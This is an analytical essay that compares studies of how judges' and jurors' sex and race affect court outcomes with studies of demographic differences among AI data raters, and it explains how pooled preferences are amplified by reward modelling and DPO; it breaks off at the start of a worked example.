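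Cohen and Yang used that ruling to test whether judges' preferences have more effect when the rules are looser. After the ruling, the difference between Republican and Democratic appointees in the racial gap grew from 2.4 months to 4.7. The difference in the sex gap grew from 0.8 months to 1.8, although that change could be due to chance. Judges' preferences do seem to matter more when judges have more discretion, at least on race. But this makes Schanzenbach's finding harder to explain, because his data came from the years when the guidelines were binding. Most of Cohen and Yang's data came from after the ruling, when a difference between female and male judges should have been easier to see.

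The defendants' age is another possible explanation. Judges may see themselves partly as guardians in juvenile cases, and female judges may know more about girls' lives or feel more sympathy for them. However, *Judges, Juveniles, and In-Group Bias* (Depew, Eren and Mocan, 2017) used random assignment in juvenile courts in Louisiana, another southern state, and found that judges were more likely to place defendants of their own race in custody and gave them longer sentences. Race and sex may work differently, but youth alone doesn't seem to make judges favour people like themselves.

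Some researchers think favouritism towards one's own group depends mainly on salience, meaning how prominent a shared identity is in the judge's mind. Ash and colleagues tested this by looking at crimes against women, and at cases where the victim and the defendant were of different sexes. They found no sign that judges favoured their own sex in either. They found a small advantage, about 3 percentage points, for defendants who shared a rare surname with the judge. In India, sharing a rare surname often indicates a shared caste. This may be because judges feel closer to members of a small community than to everyone of their own sex.

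The Chinese evidence also fits poorly with a simple version of this idea. The favouritism was weaker in regions with more traditional views of men and women, where people might be expected to notice a person's sex more. Cai and colleagues suggest that conservative expectations may discourage female judges from openly favouring women.

Differences in offences explain little of the South Carolina result. The girls' cases were less serious on average and more often involved trouble at school, so female judges could have widened the gap just by being lenient about school offences. But when Eren and colleagues accounted for possible differences in how female and male judges respond to the type and severity of the offence, the estimate fell only from 2.6 points to 2.4.

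For adults, we still don't know what role the offence plays, and this matters most for Schanzenbach's finding. Cohen and Yang's data include the judge's sex, the offence and the sentence in each case, so a researcher could estimate d for serious federal offences alone, before and after *Booker*. If d were clearly positive in the cases before *Booker*, Schanzenbach's finding would look much stronger.

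## How could a more mixed group of judges change outcomes?

If a court replaces a male judge with a woman, its decisions could change in four ways. She may decide his share of the cases differently because her leanings differ from his (replacement). Her arrival may change how her colleagues decide (a peer effect). Her experience may lead her to read certain evidence differently (knowledge). Her decisions may also depend on who chose her and why, because the women who become judges are not typical of women in general (selection).

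Replacement and peer effects are about whose decisions change, while knowledge and selection help explain why a new judge would decide differently. A single appointment can involve all four.

### Replacement

If ten judges share a court's cases equally, replacing one of them changes the court's average outcome by a tenth of the difference between the new judge's average and the old judge's. The replacement changes the gap between two groups of defendants only if the gap in the new judge's decisions is larger or smaller than the gap in the old judge's.

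Cohen and Yang's results on appointing party show that judges differ enough for replacing some of them to matter. Severity can also differ a good deal between female and male judges. *Judge Peer Effects in the Courthouse* (Eren and Mocan, 2020) reports that in Louisiana's juvenile courts from 1998 to 2012, female judges incarcerated 22% of the young people they sentenced and male judges 13%. If that difference held for a new appointee, replacing one man with a woman in a courthouse of ten judges would raise its incarceration rate by about 0.9 percentage points.

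Replacing one judge changes outcomes less when several judges vote on each case, because the others can outvote the new judge. The effect then depends largely on whether she influences the others.

### Colleagues on appeal panels

Three judges usually decide a federal appeal in the United States by majority vote. *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging* (Boyd, Epstein and Martin, 2010) examines these judges' votes in 13 areas of law. It compares the votes of men who sat with a woman to those of men who sat only with other men, matched so that the judges and cases were otherwise alike.

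In cases about sex discrimination at work, male judges were 12 to 14 percentage points more likely to side with the person alleging discrimination when a woman sat on the panel. For a male judge of roughly average ideology, having a woman on the panel raised the chance by almost 85%. Female judges were also about 10 percentage points more likely than male judges to take that side.

An invented example shows how much a judge's influence on colleagues can add to the effect of her own vote. Suppose a man on an all-male panel backs the plaintiff 15% of the time, and a woman does so 25% of the time. If the judges vote independently, an all-male panel finds for the plaintiff in 6% of cases. Replacing one man with a woman raises this to 9% if the men vote as before, but to 18% if her presence makes each man back the plaintiff 28% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real colleagues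 discuss their cases and seldom vote independently.

Boyd and colleagues found no consistent effects in the other 12 areas, which included abortion, sexual harassment, affirmative action, race and disability discrimination, the death penalty and campaign finance. Some of these samples were too small to reveal a modest effect, such as the 270 votes in abortion cases and 149 in campaign finance cases. But the samples for sexual harassment (952 votes) and disability discrimination (1,648) were similar in size to or larger than the one for sex discrimination (1,075). With 13 areas to test, one striking result could be due to chance, though several earlier studies had also found an effect in sex discrimination cases.

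Boyd and colleagues concluded from this pattern that female judges had useful information about discrimination at work, which their male colleagues found persuasive. The pattern fits two other explanations less well. If women had a generally different way of judging, differences should appear across all areas of law. If female judges acted as representatives of women, they should also vote differently on abortion and harassment, and their male colleagues would have no particular reason to follow them.

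The result on harassment fits this view poorly, because many women have relevant experience of harassment too. Boyd and colleagues argued that the information should matter mainly for employment discrimination, but acknowledged that other scholars wanted to include harassment and abortion. Men might also have gone along with a female colleague to avoid a dispute. The researchers would have needed more panels with two women and one man to test that properly, and such panels were rare.

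A court's procedures can affect how much influence one member has. *What men don't see* covers disputes between EU institutions and their staff at the Court of Justice of the European Union from 2000 to 2025. In that court, a lead judge prepares the case and presents it to the others. Female judges affected the outcome when they had this role, but not when they were only members of the panel.

Gill, Kagan and Marouf (2015) tested whether male judges in US immigration appeals are harder on male immigrants and easier on female ones than female judges are. They found elements of both tendencies, and the relative success of men and women changed significantly when women joined the panel. This gives Schanzenbach's idea of paternalism some support, although deciding an immigration appeal is very different from setting a prison sentence.

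### Colleagues of judges who sit alone

Trial judges usually decide alone, but they may talk about their work with colleagues in the same courthouse. Eren and Mocan studied 20,244 cases of first-time juvenile offenders, decided by 138 judges in 59 Louisiana courthouses. They compared each judge's decisions over time, as colleagues left and others arrived. When the share of women among a judge's colleagues rose by 10 percentage points, the judge became about 1 percentage point more likely to incarcerate an offender, a relative increase of 7%. Sentences also grew by about 6 days on average.

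Only female judges changed their decisions when they had more female colleagues. In a courthouse with two women among ten judges, replacing a man with a third woman would make female judges 2.6 percentage points more likely to incarcerate boys and 1.9 points more likely to incarcerate girls. Because they would become harsher to both, this peer effect would do little to narrow a gap that favours girls.

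Male judges did not noticeably change how they treated either sex. This counts against one defence of Schanzenbach's finding, the argument that female colleagues make male judges less lenient to women. But a result about young offenders in one state is weak evidence about adults in federal courts.

Eren and Mocan suggest that female judges follow the men's habits when heavily outnumbered, and act on their own inclinations once there are more women. Women and men incarcerated at similar rates where they had few female colleagues, but where they had many, women incarcerated 34% of defendants and men 14%. After the researchers adjusted for the courthouse, the year and the traits of judges and defendants, the contrast was smaller, with women 7 percentage points more likely than men to incarcerate where female colleagues were few and 12 points more likely where they were many. The strictness of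 a judge's colleagues did not predict the judge's own decisions, which makes it less likely that the women were adjusting to stricter colleagues.

Although the courts assigned these cases at random, Louisiana voters elect the judges, so a judge's mix of colleagues was not random. A shocking crime could lead voters to elect more women and also make judges tougher. The result held when Eren and Mocan dropped the years around major elections, and it is hard to see why such a crime would affect only the female judges.

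A judge's colleagues may also reduce disparities. A study of about 431,000 felony cases from 1995 to 2013 in Cook County, Illinois, found that white judges in the main Chicago courthouse became less likely to incarcerate Black defendants as the share of Black judges there grew. Their treatment of white defendants hardly changed. By the study's estimates, raising the number of Black judges in a courthouse of 30 from three to six would cut the gap in incarceration rates between Black and white defendants from 17 percentage points to 13.

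The suburban courthouses showed no clear effect. Nearly all of the county's Black criminal judges worked in the city, so suburban judges seldom saw them. This fits an explanation based on contact between colleagues. However, the share of Black judges may have changed over the years for many reasons, and other changes in Chicago may explain part of the result. In Louisiana, the race of a judge's colleagues made no difference.

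### Juries and larger panels

In Florida, court officials call and number potential jurors at random, and the first six whom neither side removes become the jury. Lawyers can influence who remains, but not the original order. In *The Effect of Own-Gender Jurors on Conviction Rates*, Hoekstra and Street (2021) used that order to predict how many women each jury would have. They studied 2,937 charges in two large counties.

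Across all charges, having more jurors of the defendant's sex had no clear effect on convictions. But on drug charges, one more such juror reduced the chance of conviction by 30 to 36 percentage points, mostly because juries with more women convicted fewer women. Adding women to juries would therefore tend to widen any gap that favours women on those charges.

An effect that large from one juror is surprising, and the true effect may well be smaller. When Hoekstra and Street randomly shuffled the jurors' sexes 10,000 times, between 1% and 7% of the shuffles gave a result at least as extreme, depending on the adjustments. They found no similar effect for driving, property or violent offences. But Florida requires a unanimous verdict, so one juror can block a conviction without persuading anyone, which makes a large effect easier to believe. It also means we can't tell from the verdicts whether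 the extra women changed other jurors' minds.

Hoekstra and Street also describe earlier research on England, where women first joined juries in 1919. The overall conviction rate did not change, but juries convicted more often for sex offences, and the conviction rate for violent crimes against women rose relative to the rate for those against men. As with the American appeal panels, the effect depended on the subject of the case.

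The Greek Supreme Court assigns each criminal appeal to one of three divisions by the defendant's surname, and a panel, usually of five judges, decides it by majority vote. In *Gender Representation and Collective Decision-Making in Expert Committees*, Megalokonomou (2026) studied about 3,700 of these appeals. A 10-percentage-point rise in the share of women on a panel made it 1 to 1.5 percentage points more likely to reject the appeal, which leaves the lower court's decision in place. The effect appeared mainly on panels with at least three women.

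Panels with more women also took longer to decide, especially in complex cases and when the judges had sat together before. Megalokonomou infers that women changed how the whole panel deliberated. But the measure is the number of days between the hearing and the ruling, which could also reflect how busy the judges were.

Women may not need a majority to change outcomes. In an earlier version of the research, *Does the Share of Female Judges Assigned to Supreme Court Cases Affect Trials' Outcomes?* (2023), Megalokonomou concluded that adding one woman was enough. In cases with a single plaintiff, panels with about one woman rejected appeals 20 percentage points more often than all-male panels. Panels that averaged more than half women rejected them only 6 points more often than all-male panels, a difference that could be due to chance. The two versions use similar numbers of appeals, so the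 result probably depends on which cases the analysis includes and how it groups the panels.

### Knowledge

Boyd and colleagues' explanation depends on female judges knowing something relevant that their male colleagues don't. In *Fight like a Woman*, Laneuville and Possebom (2024) looked for more direct evidence in 4,358 domestic-violence cases from the Brazilian state of São Paulo, where courts assign cases at random within a district. Male judges convicted in 32% of cases. Female judges were 10 percentage points more likely to convict than men at similar stages of their careers.

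Female judges might be stricter in general, so the researchers also compared conviction rates for other offences. In assaults unrelated to domestic violence, such as bar fights, female and male judges convicted at about the same rate. The difference between them was about 8 percentage points larger in domestic-violence cases. For other crimes with similarly light sentences, many of them thefts, female judges were about 2 points more likely to convict, and the difference was about 3 points larger for domestic violence. The comparison with other assaults is more convincing because the acts are more alike and the statistical evidence is stronger.

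Laneuville and Possebom tested whether female judges read evidence differently from male judges by separating out the cases in which police caught the defendant in the act. In those cases, women were 4 percentage points more likely than men to convict, a difference that could be due to chance. In the remaining cases, which relied more on testimony, women were 13 points more likely to convict. The researchers take this as a sign that women and men interpret testimony differently.

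That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. Both estimates are imprecise, and the 9-point difference between them could be due to chance. Male judges convicted in only 35% of cases even when police had caught the defendant in the act, so this evidence was apparently far from decisive. Female judges would also differ from male judges mostly where the evidence was doubtful if they required less proof in domestic-violence cases.

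Sympathy for the victim may also matter. Female judges were 9 percentage points more likely than male judges to convict and mention in the ruling that the victim was a partner or former partner, but only 1 point more likely to convict without mentioning it. Judges wrote the rulings themselves, though, so women may simply have mentioned the relationship more often. Higher courts did not overturn women's rulings in these cases more often than men's, so the appeals provide no evidence that the additional convictions were mistakes.

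Without the adjustment for judges' careers, the difference between female and male judges was only 4 points and could be due to chance. The unadjusted figure is a better guide to what happens when a court gains more women, because new judges bring their actual careers with them.

### Selection

Researchers often adjust for judges' ideology or experience to isolate the effect of sex or race. The adjusted results can mislead someone who wants to know what new appointments will do. In an invented example, liberal men side with plaintiffs 50% of the time and liberal women 55%, while conservative men do so 30% of the time and conservative women 35%. Within each ideology, women are 5 points more favourable to plaintiffs. But if half of the men and only a fifth of the women are liberal, men side with plaintiffs 40% of the time overall and women 39%, so adding such women to the court would slightly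 hurt plaintiffs.

Political scientists avoided these adjustments in a study of about 265,000 civil rights cases in 20 federal trial courts. Using cases that each court had assigned at random, they compared women and judges of colour with white men appointed by presidents of the same party. Among Democratic appointees, they found no significant difference in outcomes.

Among Republican appointees, cases before women and judges of colour were 2.2 percentage points less likely to settle and 1.2 points more likely to end in a win for the defendant. The researchers count both as more conservative results because plaintiffs in these cases usually allege discrimination or another violation of their rights. The differences are small but slightly larger than the average differences between Republican and Democratic appointees. Female plaintiffs did no better before female judges than before white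 men.

The researchers explain this pattern with a theory of bargaining. The Senate must confirm the president's nominees for federal judge, and for the judges in the study, presidents usually needed some support from the other party. Suppose Democratic senators want liberal judges but also want a more diverse bench. They will accept a somewhat more conservative nominee if she is a woman than if he is a white man, so a Republican president can get a more conservative judge confirmed by nominating a woman.

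If Republican senators care only about ideology, a Democratic president cannot win the same concession from them by nominating a woman, so the women Democrats appoint should be no more liberal than the men. If Republicans disliked diversity, Democratic presidents would have to win their votes by choosing women and judges of colour who were more moderate, but the results show no sign of that either.

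Some facts about appointments fit the theory. Between 1977 and 2020, women and judges of colour made up 48% of Democratic presidents' appointees and 26% of Republican presidents'. Republican presidents also seem to have chosen women and judges of colour more often when they needed Democratic votes. Of those they appointed, 62% were confirmed while Republicans were a minority in the Senate, compared with about 49% of the white men they appointed.

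However, the researchers did not observe the bargaining. They could not tell whether Republican presidents sought out especially conservative women and judges of colour, or whether the available candidates were already more conservative. Either way, the effect of appointing more women depends partly on which president appoints them.

### What each route requires

Courts may meet conditions that a rater pool does not, especially if the raters work alone and a contractor recruits them.

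Replacement can change outcomes only if the new members judge the relevant cases differently and their judgements affect the decision. A trial judge normally decides the sentence alone, and a single Florida juror can block a conviction, but under majority vote a few new members may not change the result. For a rater pool, the effect depends on whether groups of raters choose different answers and whether the rule for combining their answers preserves those differences.

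Peer effects require some contact. The judges in Chicago's suburbs did not respond to colleagues they rarely saw, and in the EU court it mattered who presented the case to the others. Raters who never see each other's labels or discuss their work can't influence each other in this way. The contractor could create such influence by having raters discuss disagreements or showing them what others chose.

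Knowledge matters when the evidence is open to interpretation and some decision-makers have relevant experience. A rater's experience might help them compare two answers about harassment at work, but it probably wouldn't help them check a sum. Raters must also be free to use their experience, and detailed instructions may leave little room for it.

Selection depends on who chooses the members and by what standard. A contractor hiring raters doesn't have to bargain with a rival party, but its pay, language requirements and entry tests still determine which women join the pool. OpenAI used one such test for InstructGPT, screening raters for agreement.

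## Do different groups of raters label AI outputs differently?

Replacing some raters with others can change a model only if the new raters give different labels. Researchers have found differences between racial groups in several tasks, but women and men give similar labels in most tasks. Most of these studies asked people to rate how harmful or offensive something was, often a comment from social media. Raters who help train a chatbot more often choose between two answers, and group differences in ratings may not appear in those choices.

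### Who the raters are

AI companies have published little about their raters. In 2022, OpenAI reported that it had hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, 19 of whom answered a voluntary survey. Half of the respondents were men and 44% were women, and about three quarters were under 35. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. With so few respondents, each person accounts for about 5 percentage points, and the contractors who didn't answer may have differed from those who did.

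Anthropic doesn't say in its 2026 system card who its crowd workers are. Researchers inside AI companies may lack this information too. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, compared a varied pool of raters with raters trained in safety policy. They had no demographic data on the trained raters, so they could not tell whether the two groups' ratings differed because of training or background.

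Public datasets have a similar gap. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) cites a review of 63 offensive-language datasets, only 12 of which included detailed information about the annotators.

For most current chatbots, outsiders don't know how many people labelled the answers, where they live or what share of them are women. Researchers who want to compare groups usually recruit their own raters, often through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. These raters may behave differently from a company's own raters, especially if the company screens them for agreement, as OpenAI did.

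### Offensive comments

Pei and Jurgens built a dataset called POPQUORN with 1,484 raters, recruited to match the US population in sex, age and race. In one of its four tasks, 262 people each scored 50 Reddit comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). The researchers favoured borderline comments because they expected a rater's background to matter most for those.

Women's and men's scores differed by only 0.02 points, which could easily be due to chance. Black raters' scores for the same comment were about 0.29 points higher than White raters' scores and 0.59 points higher than Hispanic raters' scores. Scores from raters aged 60 to 64 were about 0.31 points higher than those from the youngest group.

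These differences have a modest effect on a pool's average score. If Black raters replaced White raters in a tenth of the pool, the average would rise by about 0.03 points.

The racial difference is also less certain than it first appears. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed the same scores and found no clear effect of race, sex, age or any other recorded trait on its own. Unlike Pei and Jurgens, they accounted for individual raters' tendency to score everything high or low.

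The roughly 13,000 scores came from only 262 people, about 50 each. A sample of that size that matches the US population would include only about 35 Black raters. If a few of them happen to be strict, each adds about 50 high scores, and an analysis that treats every score as separate evidence will overstate the certainty of any finding about the group. Studies of small courts have the same problem.

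Maurer and colleagues used a method that shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, so they may have missed a real difference between groups. They did find that raters' backgrounds mattered for particular kinds of comment. For example, older raters' scores depended more on whether a comment contained hateful words.

### Unsafe replies and harmful images

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In one part of the data, 123 US raters each judged the same 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 raters for careless work, leaving 104. A reply counted as unsafe if the rater saw any of several problems in it, such as harmful content, unfair bias or misinformation.

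Because everyone judged every conversation, no group could have received a worse set.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed these ratings together with others from the United States and India, for a total of 252 raters. In one conversation, the user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Among Black raters, 70% called this reply unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. Women and men differed much less, at 61% and 55%.

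Across all 1,340 conversations, however, neither race nor sex had a clear effect on its own. Only about 22% of the 350 conversations were on racial topics, so a difference that appears mainly in those conversations would be hard to see in an overall average.

Some combinations of race and sex seemed to matter. South Asian women were less likely than White raters to call a reply safe. East Asian women's odds of calling one unsafe were about half those of White men, though only 24 raters were East Asian. Overall, taking such combinations into account raised the share of the variation that the raters' traits and the phase of data collection could explain only from 28% to 30%.

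The majority of raters also disagreed with the company's own safety experts, whose job is to apply a safety policy, in 34% of the 350 conversations. In nearly all of these cases, the expert called the reply unsafe and the majority called it safe.

Rastogi and colleagues asked 637 people to rate the harm in AI-generated images. They recruited nearly equal numbers from each of 30 combinations of sex, age and ethnicity. A woman had a 55% chance of scoring an image as more harmful than a man did, where 50% would mean no difference. The chance was 57% for a Black rater compared with a White rater.

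These differences nearly disappeared when the researchers asked how harmful other people would find the image. The figures were then 52% for women compared with men and 53% for Black raters compared with White raters. The composition of a rater pool can therefore matter more when the instructions ask raters for their own reactions than when they ask raters to predict other people's.

Small average differences can still change some verdicts. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and averaged their scores, as companies often do. Among the 450 images chosen to test for bias, all-Black, all-Latino and all-South Asian panels each flagged 24 to 28 (about 5% to 6%) that panels of raters from outside that group passed. In each category of harm, panels of women flagged 9 to 14 images that panels of men passed. The researchers had favoured images on which the trained raters disagreed,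 so the effect on ordinary images is probably smaller.

### Posts about the rater's own group

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested whether raters are most alert to harm against their own group, using 6,822 posts about eight groups, including women, Muslims and Black people. The posts came from a collection of machine-generated statements, and many had an invented conversation added. Six people rated how toxic each post would be to the group it was about. Normally three were insiders, who belonged to that group, and three were outsiders.

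Outsiders saw more harm than insiders in posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but less in posts about Asian people. The differences were weaker for posts about Latino and Mexican people. So insiders do not always find more offence than outsiders in posts about their own group.

Suvarna and colleagues use the term "amplified harm" for cases where outsiders object to a post that insiders consider harmless, and they suggest that outsiders may be overestimating the harm. They chose to treat the insiders' labels as correct, which is reasonable when the question is how a post affects insiders. Schanzenbach made a similar choice when he took female judges' sentences as the neutral standard.

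Insiders and outsiders reached different verdicts on 27.5% of the posts. Much of this disagreement may be due to chance rather than group membership, because each panel had only three raters. If every rater, insider or outsider, had the same 20% chance of calling a certain post toxic, two panels of three deciding by majority vote would still disagree 19% of the time.

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites research on four language tasks in which annotators also contradicted their own answers about a quarter of the time. The direction of the disagreements in *ModelCitizens* is therefore more informative than the total, because random inconsistency would not make outsiders harsher on posts about women and more lenient on posts about Asian people.

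When the researchers added invented comments before and after a post as context, insiders and outsiders disagreed less about posts on Asian and Black people but more about posts on the other six groups.

### How a majority vote can hide a group

When a developer keeps only the majority's answer, it can hide disagreement between groups of raters, as in the conversation about the lynching tree. If 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters call the reply unsafe, the majority's answer depends on the share of raters from each group.

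| Make-up of the pool | Share calling the reply unsafe | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50% Black, 50% White | 53% | Unsafe |
| 20% Black, 80% White | 43% | Not unsafe |

In the second pool, most Black raters object, but the final label doesn't show this. An average would at least show that 43% of the pool objected.

Even if a pool of raters matches the population, the few raters who label each item usually won't. Aroyo and colleagues note that most projects use only three to five raters per item. If 13% of a pool is Black and the developer picks five raters at random for each item, about half of the items will have no Black rater. With three raters per item, about two thirds will have none.

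*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz, 2021) measured how well majority votes represented the annotators who cast them. On the scale used, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In a dataset where 82 annotators labelled the emotions in short texts, 27 of them scored below 0.3 for agreement with the majority's label for disgust. The majority's label for joy represented most annotators about equally well.

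They also examined a dataset in which 1,481 people judged whether texts were positive or negative. White annotators' agreement with the majority averaged 0.42, and Black annotators' averaged 0.37. Agreement did not differ significantly between women and men, or among conservatives, moderates and liberals.

The racial difference was statistically significant, but the evidence for it is weaker than that suggests. The reported test used about 2,400 data points, many more than the number of annotators, so it may have counted some people more than once. A small group also tends to agree less with the majority because it supplies fewer of the votes.

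### Differences between groups and within them

Even if the racial difference is real, race is a weak predictor of any one annotator's agreement with the majority. Average agreement differed by 0.05 between White and Black annotators, about a fifth of the standard deviation within each group (0.26 for White annotators and 0.27 for Black annotators).

If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve, then in about 55% of random pairs of one White and one Black annotator, the White annotator would agree with the majority more. In a pool with equal numbers of each, race would account for less than 1% of the variation in agreement.

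The ecological fallacy is the assumption that an individual must resemble the average of their group. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much a person's group reveals about their labels. They trained models to predict whether each of 5,002 annotators would label online comments as toxic. One model learned only from each person's earlier labels. Another also used the person's sex, age, education or sexual orientation. For a third, the researchers randomly shuffled people among the groups to make the group information meaningless.

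The real groups did not significantly improve the predictions. For women's labels, accuracy was 62.23 out of 100 for the model without groups, 62.25 with real groups, and 62.41 with shuffled groups.

Groups may still differ. The models already had about 17 labels from each person on average, so they could learn personal habits directly, and knowing the person's sex or age added little. Group information might help more in predicting a new person's labels. The comments also covered many subjects, and the researchers expected group information to be more useful for comments about the groups themselves.

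The composition of a rater pool can slightly shift its average label even when a rater's group is almost useless for predicting that person's next answer. In a large pool, individual differences in strictness largely average out, but a difference between group averages remains.

In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) found that women's odds of labelling a tweet sexist were about 6% higher than men's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They analysed 6,920 tweets in English and Spanish. Six people had labelled each tweet as sexist or not, and the analysis covered about 650 annotators.

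Ethnicity seemed to matter more. The odds that a Latino annotator would call a tweet sexist were less than half those for a White annotator. The estimate for Black annotators is hard to interpret. Their odds were 5.5 times those of White annotators, but annotators living in Africa had only 0.06 times the odds of those living in Europe. Together, these estimates imply that a Black annotator in Africa had about 0.3 times the odds of a White annotator in Europe. Ethnicity and place of residence are related, and their estimated effects are large and opposite, so the data may not have separated them well.

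Mohammadi and colleagues concluded that the tweets mattered far more than the annotators' backgrounds. They attributed 92% of the variation in labels to differences between tweets, but the variances they reported show that the tweets account for about 79% and differences between individual annotators for about 13%. The remaining 8% is the random noise that this kind of model assumes, although the researchers suggest that it measures the influence of demographic traits.

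The main conclusion still holds, because a tweet's content mattered much more than who annotated it. The 13% measures how much annotators differed after the model adjusted for their sex, age, ethnicity, education and region, so two people with the same recorded background could still apply quite different standards.

### Would a second pool give the same labels?

If people vary this much within groups, two pools with the same demographics might label differently. Maurer and colleagues tested this with a dataset in which 4,309 people from several countries rated how toxic online comments were. They split the annotators into two random halves with similar backgrounds. Both halves had rated the same comments under the same instructions.

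The researchers then looked in each half for traits that affected the ratings, alone or in combination with features of the text. Only about half of the effects they found appeared in both halves. In one half, for example, Egyptian annotators reacted differently from others to abusive words, but this effect was not clear in the other half.

The only personal trait that mattered by itself in both halves was how much moral importance the person gave to protecting others from harm. Sex, age and country had no consistent effect on their own.

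Chance would explain some of the mismatch. Suppose every effect is real, but researchers have only a 70% chance of detecting it in each half. They would then detect 49% of the effects in both halves and 42% in just one, so only about 54% of the effects they detected would appear in both. An effect that failed to reappear may therefore still be real, but a finding from a single pool doesn't reliably predict the result in the next.

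A "representative" pool matches the population on the traits that the developer chose to count, but another pool that matches equally well might show different patterns. Each half in this test had more than 2,000 people. The patterns in a pool of 40 contractors, like the one for InstructGPT, would depend much more on who happened to join.

### Which tasks show differences?

Studies of other tasks have mixed results. In *P1SCO*, Cercas Curry, De Francisci Morales and Aiello (2026) asked 543 people in Britain and the United States what social meaning they saw in online comments, such as support, conflict or humour. People could choose several labels for each comment. Men chose slightly more labels than women, and they differed somewhat in which labels they used, but the platform a comment came from mattered more.

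The table compares women's and men's labels across the main studies.

| Task | Raters | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments (Pei and Jurgens) | 262 | No clear difference |
| Finding answers in a passage (Pei and Jurgens) | 459 | Accuracy 0.03 lower on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Safety of chatbot replies (Homan and colleagues) | 252 | No clear difference overall |
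| Harm in AI-generated images (Rastogi and colleagues) | 637 | 55% chance of giving the higher score |
| Sexism in tweets (Mohammadi and colleagues) | About 650 | No clear difference |
| Social meaning of comments (Cercas Curry and colleagues) | 543 | 1.70 labels per comment, compared with men's 1.83 |

Differences by race or ethnicity appear more often, mainly when people judge offensiveness, harm or bias. They are most plausible when the material concerns a particular group, as with the conversation about lynching. Xu and Jurgens surveyed more than 110 works and note that demographic traits do not consistently explain disagreement on less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar, whether a text is positive, or whether one sentence follows from another.

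However, groups can differ even on questions with a correct answer. When Pei and Jurgens asked people to find answers in a passage, Hispanic raters scored 0.09 lower than White raters on the same accuracy scale, and people with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher than those who had only finished high school. The researchers suggest that unequal education and economic opportunity may be the reason, but they could not test this. Since some differences between groups are not differences in values, a developer may want to preserve some and correct others.

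The table includes no tasks in which raters choose between two answers, as they do when giving preference labels. Differences in strictness can disappear in such comparisons. If one rater gives two answers harm scores of 2 and 3, and a stricter rater gives them 3 and 4, both will prefer the first answer.

If Black raters scored every comment 0.29 points higher than White raters, the two groups would still make the same choices between comments. Their choices would differ only if they ranked the comments differently.

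Differences between raters that depend on the content are therefore the most likely to affect preference labels. Outsiders in *ModelCitizens* were harsher than insiders on some subjects and more lenient on others, so the groups could disagree about which of two answers is worse.

There is less evidence about choices than about ratings. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgements. For each described situation, people chose the better of two actions, only one of which displayed a certain trait. All the demographic groups chose that action about equally often. The groups could still have made opposite choices in particular situations, and choosing between actions is not quite the same as choosing between a chatbot's answers.

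Mohammadi and colleagues cite other research in which people rated chatbots' answers for qualities such as helpfulness and creativity. Those ratings did vary with the raters' age, sex and culture, so groups may also disagree about answers that contain nothing offensive.

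## How do raters' preferences pass into a trained model?

If two groups of raters choose different answers, changing the mix of raters changes the training labels, but the chatbot's answers may not change by the same amount. In a court where one judge decides each case, replacing some of the judges shifts the average outcome in proportion to how many are new. Standard preference training, however, tends to exaggerate whatever most raters prefer. In theory, a large change in the pool can therefore leave the chatbot almost unchanged if the majority still prefers the same answer, while a small change that shifts the majority can reverse the chatbot's usual answer.

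### From choices to scores

Developers usually fit a reward model to raters' choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have the scores a and b, the chance that a rater picks A is:

chance of picking A = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. A's chance depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give A a 50% chance, a lead of 0.85 gives it 70%, and a lead of 2.2 gives it 90%.

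Training searches for the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most likely. If raters picked A over B in 70% of comparisons, the best-fitting score for A is 0.85 higher than the score for B.

The reward model receives the question and the answers, but no information about who the rater was. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls such missing information "hidden context". *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the typical procedure as fitting one reward model to everyone's choices together. If a share w of the labels comes from group F and the rest from group M, the reward model learns from a pooled preference:

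p = (1 − w) × pM + w × pF

In this formula, pM and pF are the chances that a member of each group picks answer A.

### From scores to answers

The training algorithm then adjusts the chatbot to get the highest possible value of:

average score − β × distance from the starting chatbot

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the probabilities of the answers have changed. The penalty weight, β, sets the size of the penalty for a given distance. With no penalty, the chatbot would do best by always giving the higher-scoring answer, however small the difference in scores.

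With a penalty, each further rise in the probability of A costs more than the last. The best compromise is the point where the extra penalty equals the extra score. When A and B are the only possible answers, that point is:

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × e^((a − b) / β)

The odds of A are its probability divided by the probability of B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, e^(a − b) equals p / (1 − p), which is the raters' own odds of picking A. The result is therefore:

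odds of A after training = odds of A before training × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the exponent is 10. If raters pick A 60% of the time, the odds of their picking A are 1.5, and 1.5 to the tenth power is about 58. A chatbot that gave both answers equally often before training would afterward give A about 58 times for every B, or about 98% of the time.

DPO rests on the same formula, as Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi explain in *BA-DPO* (2026), so perfect DPO training would produce the same chatbot.

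### A worked example

In this invented example, a manager asks a chatbot how to deal with an employee who broke a rule. Answer A is to give an informal warning, and answer B is to hold a formal hearing. When the employee is a woman, raters in group M pick answer A, the milder one, 70% of the time.

The table gives results for two versions of group F, one whose members pick the milder answer 50% of the time and one whose members pick it 20% of the time. The chatbot starts by giving both answers equally often, and the penalty weight is 0.1.

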